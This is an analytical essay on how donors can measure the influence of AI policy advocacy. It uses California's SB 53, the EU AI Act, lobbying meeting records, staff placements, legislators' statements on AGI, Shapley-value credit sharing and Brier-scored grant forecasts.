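The official record shows the opponents' influence on SB 53 more clearly than the sponsors'. The Assembly committee listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Neither house credited a sponsor with a particular clause as plainly.

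The committee didn't say which opponent won which change. Nine organisations had registered opposition to SB 53 or asked for amendments, whereas the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations against SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were still lobbying, but mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* cites a Politico report that legislators softened one disclosure rule partly at the industry's request. Wiener may also have accepted cuts because he didn't want a second veto.

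Whether SB 53's final $1 million fine counts as a gain or a loss for the bill's supporters depends on which draft it is compared with. The San Francisco Public Press describes a $10 million fine as part of the original draft, which makes the final figure look like a 90% cut. But the July 8 version left the amount blank, and compared with that version, the $1 million fine is a gain.

### The EU AI Act

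More people claim credit for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, than for SB 53, and there is no list of sponsors to check. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use, for instance in hiring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments added an article about these models to a draft that November, and the European Parliament wrote its own stricter rules in 2023. Under the final act of 2024, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

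In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, urged lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems, and it presents this as a main part of its work on the EU AI Act. Its submissions show that it asked early, and lawmakers moved in that direction over successive drafts. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first of these drafts and the Parliament's stricter rules, and its release may have persuaded politicians who had never read a submission.

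Evidence about the other side comes largely from documents that the EU released on request. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, uses such documents to describe how Google and Microsoft tried to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose systems to the companies that deploy them. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) published a paper in which OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The Parliament's text didn't automatically treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That fits OpenAI's request, but other companies wanted the same thing.

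Late in 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of binding rules. The final EU AI Act kept binding rules, so anyone who helped defeat that proposal also has a claim to credit.

The public record has different gaps in the two cases. California names a bill's sponsors, but most of what opponents said in Wiener's office is private. In Brussels, journalists and campaigners have exposed a good deal of company lobbying by requesting the documents, so a group whose letters nobody requests will seem to have done less.

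Credit can also cross borders, since the Assembly committee named the EU act as an inspiration for SB 53. The committee didn't say how much the bill borrowed, and the laws differ. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that European developers' safety plans go privately to a government agency, while California requires public disclosure.

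### Tracing borrowed language

Researchers can look for influence by comparing the wording of proposals and laws. Burgess and colleagues built a program for this in *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016). They collected about 500,000 bills from American states and about 2,400 model bills, which are drafts that interest groups offer to legislators. Comparing every bill with every model bill would take 1.2 billion comparisons, so a search engine first selects the most likely matches. The program then applies the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It adds points for matching words, subtracts points for changed, missing or added words, and finds the passage with the highest score.

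The method can be tried on SB 53 itself. The committee's July and September summaries of the term "catastrophic risk" both contain a 33-word passage, with only three words changed between them. "Large developer" became "frontier developer", "foundation model" became "frontier model", and the number of people a disaster must kill or seriously injure fell from more than 100 to more than 50. With 2 points for a match and −1 for a changed word, the passage scores 57 out of a possible 66, so a program would correctly flag it as copied. But an advocate who got 100 changed to 50 would have altered one word and lowered the score by only 3 points, the same as replacing "large" with "frontier", even though the change brings smaller disasters within the law.

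Burgess and colleagues found 45,405 cases of text shared between bills and 14,137 of text shared between a model bill and a real one. Not all of these matches show influence, because many laws contain the same boilerplate, such as a clause that keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. Software can filter out common phrases, but it may also discard a standard phrase that a lobbyist supplied.

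Other misleading matches are harder to filter out. An August letter from Encode AI (2025) and the Secure AI Project's letter contain an identical passage about thresholds. The groups were allies and probably signed a joint letter, so the match can't show which of them wrote the passage. Part of it is also quoted from the working group's report. Similarly, SB 53 resembles New York's RAISE Act, which IAPP's *The new frontier* dates to December 2025. One may have borrowed from the other, or both may have drawn on SB 1047.

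### What text matching misses

Comparing proposals with the final law doesn't reveal removed clauses, so the trade groups that opposed SB 53 would get no credit for getting its audit requirement dropped. Comparing successive drafts would reveal the deletion, but not who asked for it.

Credit is even harder to assign for bills that fail. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. Encode says it was instrumental in rallying opposition and led five open letters, which together represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The moratorium might have blocked SB 53 altogether, so this campaign may have been worth more than any clause Encode contributed to the bill, but it would score zero on a measure based on matching text.

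The method also fails when someone rewords an idea. In July, SB 53 required a "safety and security protocol", a phrase also used in SB 1047. By September, the bill used the term "frontier AI framework" instead. A search for the old phrase would miss a requirement that had largely survived. Some of the substance also came from companies. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did, and cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, whose name matches neither phrase.

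Shared ideas are weaker evidence of influence than shared wording. In August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. The September bill let a state agency accept federal rules that were at least as strict as California's in place of the state's own. OpenAI may have influenced that clause, but trade groups had also complained about a patchwork of state laws.

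An idea's origin may leave no document. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for that bill after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. The people who talked to him there could have a better claim to credit for the bill than some of its official sponsors.

### Dividing the credit

Even a complete account of who did what wouldn't settle how to share the credit. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counterfactual impact handles shared work badly, and proposes using the Shapley value instead.

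To find a group's Shapley value, imagine the groups joining a campaign one at a time. Note how much each adds when it joins, then average over every possible order. For two groups, A and B, this gives

Shapley value of A = ½ × (value with A alone) + ½ × (value with both − value with B alone)

Suppose the law is worth 100. If both groups are necessary, group A adds nothing when it joins first and 100 when it joins second. If either group would be enough, A adds 100 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second. In both cases, A's average contribution over the two orders is 50.

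| Situation | Counterfactual credit | Total | Shapley credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups necessary | 100 each | 200 | 50 each | 100 |
| Either group sufficient | 0 each | 0 | 50 each | 100 |

The EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the shares always add up to the total and that groups that contribute equally get equal credit. This makes Shapley values suitable for dividing a prize or comparing the track records of groups that worked together.

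A donor deciding on the next grant should use counterfactual impact rather than Shapley value. Suppose groups A and B are campaigning for a law worth 100 points. If either group could win it alone and B already has all the money it needs, A's Shapley value is 50, but a grant to A would achieve nothing. Now suppose the law needs both groups, B is already committed, and A's campaign needs money that could do 70 points of good elsewhere. Funding A would produce 100 points, but a donor who credited A with only 50 would turn it down.

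The case for Shapley values is stronger when donors can't see what others will do. Suppose the law is worth 100 and needs both groups, each group costs 70, and each has its own donor. If each donor assumes that the other will pay, both expect to gain 100 for 70 and go ahead. Together they spend 140 on a law worth 100. Each group's Shapley value is 50, which is less than its cost, so donors using Shapley values would both have declined. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* even calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to handle cooperation.

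Critics reply that the two donors analysed the counterfactual badly, and could have avoided the mistake by talking to each other and comparing 140 with 100. Defenders answer that donors rarely have enough information to do this, so rough shares of credit protect them from paying twice for one result. Both replies are reasonable, but the critics are right about a donor who knows what the other funders have decided. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity assessment often assumes benefits grow smoothly with the scale of the work. A law either passes or fails, so a donor who multiplies a campaign's average result per dollar by the size of a small gift can be badly wrong about what that gift will do.

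Shapley values also depend on who counts as a separate participant. Suppose SB 53 was worth 100 points and needed Wiener, Newsom and any one of the three sponsors. A sponsor makes the difference only if it joins after both politicians and before the other two sponsors, which happens in 4 of the 120 orders. Each sponsor therefore gets 3.3 points, and Wiener and Newsom get 45 each. If the sponsors count as a single coalition, it gets 33.3 points, compared with the 10 they get in total when counted separately. If the law needed all three sponsors and they count separately, each of the five participants gets 20. Nothing in the public record shows which of these assumptions is right, so any shares a donor calculated for SB 53 would mostly reflect the donor's own assumptions.

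### The cost of claiming credit

The sponsors of SB 53 had a reason to credit others while the bill was pending. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and he would find it more awkward to reject advice from his own experts. In July, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke of protections "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission". On the day Newsom signed the bill, her group described itself as a leader of the campaign. This could be ordinary press-release writing, or the group may have waited to claim credit until doing so could no longer hurt the bill. An evaluator who read only the July statements might have given the sponsors too little credit.

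Claiming credit for a law can damage a group's relations with legislators even after the bill passes, because legislators still want voters to see the law as their own work. Opponents can quote the claim when those legislators try to amend or defend the law, and other offices may conclude that the group can't keep a confidence.

Suppose a group expects to place four more edits with the same office, each worth 10 points. If announcing its latest edit has a one in four chance of ending the relationship, the group loses 10 points on average by announcing it, as much as the edit was worth. Announcing may still make sense for a group that will close without a new grant. A donor who demands public proof is asking the group to take that risk, and the potential loss is largest for groups with the most work still to do in an office.

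California's list of bill sponsors partly avoids this problem, because the legislature publishes the names and each bill's author has accepted the association. A group can point to the list without revealing a private conversation. But the list covers whole bills, so a group that improves one line of someone else's bill gets no credit from it.

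## Access to officials: meetings, placements and public statements

Long before a law passes or fails, a policy group can report its access to officials, such as meetings, invited testimony or former trainees who now work in government. Most of this contact is private, but the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, discloses many of its officials' meetings with outside groups.

### Meetings with the European Commission

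Segerie points out in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the Commission in 2023 as civil society. His figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. The count was published in November, so it leaves out the final weeks before negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act.

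Corporate Europe Observatory treats the imbalance as a sign of privileged access, while Segerie thinks it shows that AI safety groups aren't in enough meetings. Either could be right, because the count includes only meetings that took place. If companies asked for 168 meetings and civil society for 24, officials accepted half of each group's requests. If civil society asked for 120, officials accepted only a tenth of its requests.

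Newer figures are hard to compare with these. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl counted 146 meetings between large technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025. AI came up in 58 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. That is nearly ten AI meetings a month for a few companies, while all of industry had 84 in most of 2023. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports that 13 commissioners held 84% of their 2025 meetings with business and 7.8% with civil society, but those figures concern the Commission's plans to simplify EU rules in general, not only AI.

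Part of any rise in listed meetings may come from wider disclosure. Until December 2024, only commissioners, their personal advisers (known as cabinets) and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings. The rule now covers all managers, about 1,100 more officials (Kergueno, *New data, more corporate access*, 2025). The Commission published 5,813 meetings in about four months under the new rule, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission. A group whose listed meetings rose from two to five might have done nothing differently. But wider disclosure can't explain every increase. The old rule already covered cabinets, and LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) cites a finding that companies met them more often in 2025 than in any year since records began in 2014.

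The 2023 count also left out many of the officials who dealt with the EU AI Act day to day. To learn about their contacts, Vranken (2023, *Meetings on the AI Act*) filed a freedom-of-information request on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory for all correspondence about the Act between outside groups and three units in the Commission's digital department.

The lists include little about what happened in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory used another request to obtain minutes of a March 2023 meeting in which Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate applications of AI instead of the technology itself. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) don't have to answer such requests. Some access also doesn't involve a meeting that could be listed. On 13 October 2023, four days before a new proposal on the most capable models became public, Microsoft wrote a paper for national governments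 that fitted the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside information, which could be more useful than several listed meetings.

Meeting totals also depend on whether a meeting with several organisations counts once or several times. The five companies named by AppleInsider took part in 43, 36, 35, 29 and 27 meetings. These add up to 170, more than the total of 146, so some companies must have attended together. Transparency International EU's website lists each organisation's attendance separately, so one meeting with a coalition of five charities could produce five entries.

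The Commission stopped labelling meetings by topic in 2024, so anyone who counts AI meetings has to search the descriptions. This search could miss a meeting that was entirely about AI but described as "competitiveness". The label for an organisation's type can also mislead. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly gathering of business leaders in Davos, labels itself a non-governmental organisation.

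The EU also has a Transparency Register, in which lobbyists declare their own budgets and staff. Daniel Freund (2026), an MEP, warns that the law doesn't require registration and that the quality of the data depends on what lobbyists choose to disclose. The Commission's meeting lists are better evidence in this respect because they come from officials, who gain nothing by inflating a lobbyist's total.

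### What a meeting measures

A group may meet officials often because it is losing. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, when lobbying of the Parliament peaked. The Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed that month to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and companies that opposed the idea had good reason to ask for meetings. The Parliament later chose lighter rules, which Corporate Europe Observatory attributes to the lobbying. The companies would have had just as many meetings if they had lost and the Parliament had kept the proposal.

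Even once a law is final, who won depends on which draft it is compared with, as it did with SB 53's fines. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that negotiators severely weakened most binding duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, but the result was stricter than the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had wanted.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an American experiment in which political donations helped a group get meetings. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted Congress to ban a chemical, asked for meetings with 191 members of the House of Representatives. All were from one party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, CREDO had recruited about a dozen supporters who had given money to political campaigns.

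Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 sets, nearly all containing three offices, so that the members of Congress in each set had similar voting records, ideology and years in Congress. In each set, one randomly chosen office received an email that described the visitors as political donors, and the others received the same email with "constituents" in place of "donors". Neither version mentioned the visitors having given money to that member.

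| Who met the visitors | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including these two | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Visitors described as donors were about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff. The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from eight meetings in one group and three in the other, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap (p = 0.006). Chance could easily explain the small difference in meetings of any kind (p = 0.26). A funder that counted meetings would therefore have scored the two groups almost equally, but weighting them by seniority would have given the group described as donors a much higher score for taking the same message about the same bill.

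The experiment doesn't show what a meeting changes. Nine members became co-sponsors of the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and several members whose offices never answered the meeting request co-sponsored it anyway. Congress never voted on the bill. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that these numbers reveal little about the effect on legislation. The study also covered only one organisation, one party and one bill, so the size of the gap may differ for AI.

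A person's seniority within an office also doesn't show how powerful the office is. In an online discussion of AI lobbying, a commenter who had tried it in Washington claimed that a fifth of the members of Congress hold over four-fifths of the power, and that the weakest half are the easiest to meet. The commenter offered no data, but the claim is plausible. Committee chairs largely decide which bills their committees discuss, so many groups compete for their time.

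Suppose 20 out of 100 offices have 4 points of influence each and the other 80 have 0.25 points each. One lobbyist asks all of them for a meeting. Two powerful offices and 40 weak ones agree, so she reports 42 meetings with offices that have a combined 18 points of influence. Her colleague spends the same time getting into eight powerful offices. He reports eight meetings, but those offices have a combined 32 points.

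The Center for AI Policy's 406 congressional meetings could have come from either approach. A funder could ask how many were with members of the committees likely to handle an AI bill. Congress has no committee for AI, though, so the funder and the lobbyist would both have to guess which committees those are.

### Staff placements and fellowships

Some programmes train people to work in government instead of lobbying it. Segerie founded ML4Good, which has run more than 20 AI safety bootcamps in ten countries. By his count, about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in AI safety, including some at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Others are at MATS, which trains technical researchers, so not all 150 are policy placements.

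If a programme publishes names and job titles, outsiders can check where its alumni went. It is harder to tell whether the programme made a difference, because people who apply to an AI safety bootcamp already want to work on AI safety. One test is to track the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 150 of a programme's 400 alumni had relevant jobs, and a quarter of the near-miss applicants had similar ones, about 100 of the alumni would probably have got such jobs anyway, and the programme could claim roughly 50 placements. Drawing lots among borderline applicants would make the comparison fairer, since those who narrowly missed out may have been slightly weaker candidates.

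Even those 50 may add less than they appear to. If the EU AI Office would otherwise have hired someone just as able and as concerned about safety, the placement changed one person's career but not the office's work.

Other programmes train people who are already in government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes a fellowship for mid-career conservatives in Congress and the administration, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI policy work, says congressional staff often come to him because their bosses want to do something on AI but have given them no further direction. Counting placements wouldn't measure the fellowship's effect, because the fellows had their jobs before they enrolled. The programme could instead record which AI bills they worked on in the following year, and compare them with staff who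 applied but didn't get in.

Placements in government can be a misleading measure of influence. In a forum discussion about monitoring AI governance grants, one participant suggested counting the people a programme places in government. Another replied that programmes should also show that these people can influence decisions, and gave an example. According to this commenter, an organisation reported that someone it had placed wrote the memo on an AI safety decision that went to the National Security Council, which advises the American president. But about a week before that report, the commenter said, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite. The commenter named neither the organisation nor the decision, so readers can't check the story.

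If the story is true, the placement was a great success judged by access, but it achieved nothing on that occasion. It may still have been worthwhile. An official whose advice is followed one time in four will seem to have failed after most decisions, but could do more good than anyone who never gets to write the memo.

A stronger measure would follow several decisions for each person placed. It would record what the official recommended, what the government did, and whether colleagues think it would have done the same without the advice. But officials work for the government, not the programme that trained them, and could lose their jobs for sharing internal memos. A programme that collected such memos might also look as if it were running agents inside the government. The programme could interview former colleagues after an official has left, but the answers might come years after the next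 grant decision.

### Public statements and pledges

Politicians' public statements are easier to check than their staff's private advice. Segerie reports that about 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He cites a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group. A mid-2026 count listed 39 members, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

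Segerie adds that the number has grown from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. That rate can't apply to the whole period, because five members in early 2023 would have become more than 800 by mid-2026, and Congress has only 535 voting members. Growth from five to 40 over about three and a half years is three doublings, or one every 14 months.

The AI Policy Network also helps to bring about the statements it counts. Mark Beall is its president of government affairs, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling Beall at a hearing that his testimony made clear superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. Her mention of his testimony is unusually good evidence that a group's work reached a politician. The group has a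 reason to count generously, but anyone can check its count by reading the statements.

*What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score members' statements, and reached a lower count of roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. It found no substantial quotes for 151 members. The two counts probably differ because members can discuss an idea without believing it. For example, Representative Eli Crane asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". He would count as having discussed the danger, but his question doesn't show what he believes.

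Members of Congress who take AGI seriously may also want opposite policies. *What Washington Says About AGI* includes Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie among these members, but finds they worry only about losing an AI race to China. A member with that worry might vote against a safety law for fear of slowing American companies.

The AI Policy Network's count of members who have mentioned AGI is almost evenly split between the parties. But NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, which compiled members' statements and bills, found that views on AI now largely follow party lines, with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. Both findings can be correct, because talking about AGI is different from supporting regulation. If both are, a member's party is probably a better guide to their vote on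 AI rules than whether they have mentioned AGI.

Segerie ranks politicians on four levels, from knowing that serious people are worried to pushing for safety at some political cost, and doesn't treat all 40 members as allies. He places the public discussions on the lowest two levels and only about three members of Congress on the top one. A commenter proposed eight levels, with separate ones for private and public concern, and Segerie agreed. A tracker of public statements can't distinguish a politician who is privately convinced from one who has never heard of the problem, so an advocate who persuades a politician gets no credit until that politician speaks publicly.

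A signed statement leaves much less doubt about what a politician meant. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs parliamentarians on the dangers of superintelligent AI and publishes the names of those who sign its statement. Segerie says one employee, Samuel Buteau, used the group's methods in Canada. A cross-party group of MPs signed, and the Canadian parliament held a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence, which Segerie credits to the campaign. The signatures and hearings are public, but they don't show whether MPs would have held hearings anyway as AI got more news coverage.

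Readers can easily check who signed a statement and what they endorsed. In Britain, they can also separate MPs from members of the House of Lords, who don't face voters. But the list of signatures doesn't show how many people the campaign approached. Fifty signatures from 60 briefings would suggest the briefings were persuasive, whereas 50 from 600 might mean the campaign had mostly found people who already agreed.

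A politician also risks little by making a statement before there is a bill. The bill may impose fines on a company in her district, and her party leaders may tell her to oppose it. Often she never gets to vote on it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This went much further than a speech, but a bill normally needs a committee to take it up and party leaders to schedule a vote. In Britain the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so even support from many backbenchers may not make a vote more likely.

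### Checking and inflating the numbers

| Proxy | What an outsider can check | How a group could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on an official list | Who met whom and when | Join large meetings with many other groups |
| Meetings reported only by the group | Very little, unless the office confirms them | Meet junior staff and weak offices |
| Placements | The person's employer and job title | Count people who would have got the job anyway |
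| Public remarks | The full transcript | Use a loose definition of concern |
| Signed statements | The names and the exact wording | Soften the wording until more people sign |

Signed statements are the easiest to check, and anyone can see when they have been inflated, because the wording becomes vaguer. As with policy citations, though, a group that advises officials in confidence gets no credit.

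Kalla and Broockman suggest further experiments with more forceful lobbying, and groups could use their method to learn more from meetings and statements together. Suppose a campaign picks 200 parliamentarians who have never spoken about loss of control. It briefs a random half of them and waits six months before approaching the rest. If by then 20 of the briefed parliamentarians have spoken publicly about it, compared with 5 of the others, the briefings were probably responsible for about 15 of the 20.

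The true effect could be larger, because some of those 5 may have heard the argument from colleagues who had attended a briefing. The delay would matter little if the campaign's staff couldn't have met all 200 in the first six months anyway.

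## Targets agreed in advance, or expert judgement

Few donors could run an experiment for every advocacy group they fund. In 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, proposed a cheaper method. Before paying, the donor agrees on a few target results with the grantee, who estimates the probability of each. Once a year they review the whole list, including the failures. In 2011, Teles and Schmitt had argued almost the opposite, that goals fixed in advance mislead donors about advocacy and that donors should rely on evaluators who understand politics.

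### Putting forecasts in the grant agreement

Lewars complains that donors carefully estimate what a grant might achieve but seldom find out what it did achieve. Even GiveWell, whose rigour he admires, has evaluated very few of its past grants and began doing so only in 2025. Some of those it evaluated did much better than its models predicted, and some did worse. In a report to one of Lewars's clients, a project boasted of making 20 policy recommendations. The client had to press before the project admitted that only four had taken effect, even partially. Lewars doesn't claim that this is a poor result.

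He also cites a study by Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, in which 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 earn to give, meaning they donate much of what they earn. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. Lewars thinks this makes the result more worrying, because these people are closest to the technology. But people don't learn how Congress makes decisions by working at an AI company.

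The figures come from Lewars, who doesn't explain how Future Matters found the donors or what it asked them. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the share of all such donors who can't tell could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. Lewars also doesn't report whether the same donors felt surer about technical research, the comparison most relevant to legibility bias. Future Matters also has a stake in the subject. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $301,600 grant to it for coordinating about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity.

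Future Matters attributes the donors' uncertainty to poor legibility. Lewars replies that donors choose not to know, because they don't ask the right questions at the right time. He recommends that anyone giving more than $1 million a year hire a monitoring consultant or an advisory firm with its own expertise. His own firm, Ultra Philanthropy, helps donors ask these questions for a fee and employs a monitoring specialist. This commercial interest doesn't make his proposal wrong, and a donor can try it without hiring anyone.

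### A climate group's targets

Lewars publishes a plan that his firm drew up with a climate advocacy group in 2025. Several targets refer to the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027.

| Target | Group's forecast | What the scorer would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a loan subsidy and other funding at the Department of Energy | 25% | How much other funding the department can lose |
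| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, with viable restrictions on foreign entities | 60% | Which restrictions are viable |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 119th Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% | Very little |
| Pass a reworked carbon border charge in the 120th Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% | Whether a much weaker charge counts |
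| Pass an Energy Act with meaningful regulatory reform | House 15% and Senate 30% in 2027, or House 20% and Senate 30% in 2029 | Which reforms are meaningful |
| Pass a bipartisan permitting bill, slim or full, in the 119th Congress | 65% | How slim the bill can be |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork for passing one in the 120th | 75%, if Democrats control the House | What counts as groundwork |

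The group listed results that depend on Congress and admitted that most of them would probably fail. It could have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers instead, which it could arrange whether or not anyone listened. Votes on the PROVE IT Act are public, so the donor and the group would find it hard to disagree about what happened. They could more easily disagree about whether the group had laid "groundwork", which the group has an obvious interest in judging generously.

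The plan also gives no probability that the PROVE IT Act will become law. That probability would be 6% (0.2 × 0.3) if the votes in the two chambers were independent, and 20% if the Senate were certain to pass any version that got through the House. A donor paying for a law rather than a vote needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. A bill can also pass at any time in a two-year Congress, so a yearly review will often come before anything on the list has succeeded or failed.

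### Scoring a 60% forecast

Lewars advises donors to check how well a group's forecasts are calibrated instead of counting its successes. He doesn't name a formula, but the Brier score, which researchers also use to test language models, would do. For one forecast, it is

score = (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the target is met and 0.36 if it isn't. If the true chance is 60%, the average is 0.24.

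Suppose the group believes 60% but tells the donor 90% to win the grant. Its average score worsens to 0.33. If it says 30% to make a success look impressive, its average is also 0.33. The rule therefore penalises both habits that worry Lewars, fundraisers promising too much and cautious groups promising too little.

Ranking groups by their Brier scores would be a mistake, though. A group that sets only targets it is 95% likely to meet will average about 0.05, a far better score than that of a group making honest forecasts about difficult bills. Lewars guards against this by checking closely whether targets with such high odds matter. An advocate who gave a bill a 20% chance even scores better if it dies (0.04) than if it passes (0.64), so a donor should make clear that it would much rather have the law.

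A handful of targets isn't enough to judge a group's calibration well either. A group with ten independent targets, each with a true 60% chance of being met, will meet between four and eight of them about 90% of the time. If it meets only four, it may have been overconfident or unlucky. Real targets also tend to fail together, since one election can put half of them out of reach.

### What a passed bill reveals

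A well-calibrated group may still have contributed very little. Suppose a bill has a 65% chance of passing with a group's work and a 60% chance without it. The group forecasts 65%, the bill passes, and the forecast gets a good score of 0.12, but the group's work raised the bill's chances by only 5 percentage points.

Suppose the donor first thinks it equally likely that the group raises a bill's chance of passing from 60% to 65% or has no effect. If the bill passes, the probability that the group has this effect rises from 50% to 52%. If the bill fails, it falls to about 47%. To detect the effect reliably by counting laws, the donor would need to compare almost 1,500 bills that had the group's help, more than any advocacy group will ever work on, with as many similar bills that didn't.

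Lewars distinguishes monitoring, which means tracking whether a group did what it planned, from evaluation, which means working out what difference the work made. He claims only that monitoring is easy. But a donor choosing between a lobbying campaign and a benchmark needs to know what difference each would make, and could easily mistake a list of laws passed for an answer.

An unusual clause in a bill may be worth less than a whole law, but it can be much better evidence of whether a group makes a difference. Suppose a committee has a 30% chance of adding the clause if the group works on it and a 5% chance if nobody does. If the committee adds the clause, a donor's belief that the group makes a difference rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, the belief falls only to 42%.

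To find such targets, the donor could ask for two probabilities that a target will be met, one with the group's work and one without it. Lewars's plan includes only the first. The group would have a reason to make the second low, and no result could prove it wrong, because the donor sees only what happens after paying. Outside forecasters who don't know which group is applying could estimate the second probability. Even their estimate wouldn't show what the group did. That would take evidence from the people and documents involved, such as successive drafts, dated emails and officials' accounts.

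### Judging the advocates

Teles and Schmitt would judge organisations over many years instead of checking each campaign against a plan. Their article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes how a campaign for national reform might reassure donors by listing early victories, such as winning a state ballot, signing up co-sponsors or passing a smaller law. The state victory may depend on circumstances unique to that state. The smaller law can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and it can exhaust the volunteers who worked for it. An early success may also alert opponents.

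Good advocates change their plans, and a target agreed in advance can count this against them. If the Center for AI Policy had agreed on a target in 2024 for its original model law, its later revision of the law to attract Republicans would have counted as a retreat, though it may have been sensible politics. A donor using Lewars's method could let the group replace the target, as long as the old one stayed on record with the date and reason for the change.

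Teles and Schmitt want evaluators to look for what they call strategic capacity, the ability to notice political changes, understand opponents and adapt. A list of proven methods is a poor guide to it, and donors who rely on one can miss effective new groups and keep funding tactics that no longer work. MoveOn, an American campaign group founded in 1998, faced scepticism for years because it asked its members for small, repeated actions instead of building a conventional membership organisation. It became one of the country's most effective advocacy groups for a time. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that an issue had mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone started doing it.

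Staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of requesting long reports. Teles and Schmitt admire this, and also suggest finding out which groups other advocates trust and policymakers take seriously. They compare the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who knows that official statistics have gaps, trusts some informants more than others, and learns something even from lies. A group whose young staff keep leaving for more prominent organisations would miss a yearly target for staff retention, but such an evaluator might recognise that the group is doing well because it is training people for the whole field.

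They also recommend spreading grants across many groups and strategies and judging them together. Suppose a donor makes eight independent grants, each with a one in eight chance of a major success. All eight will fail 34% of the time, even though the donor chose well. With 24 such grants, the chance of total failure falls to 4%. But a grantmaker who picks groups half as well, with a one in sixteen chance each, would still have at least one success from 24 grants 79% of the time. Waiting for more results therefore protects good grantmakers from being blamed for bad luck, but it also lets poor ones go undetected for many years.

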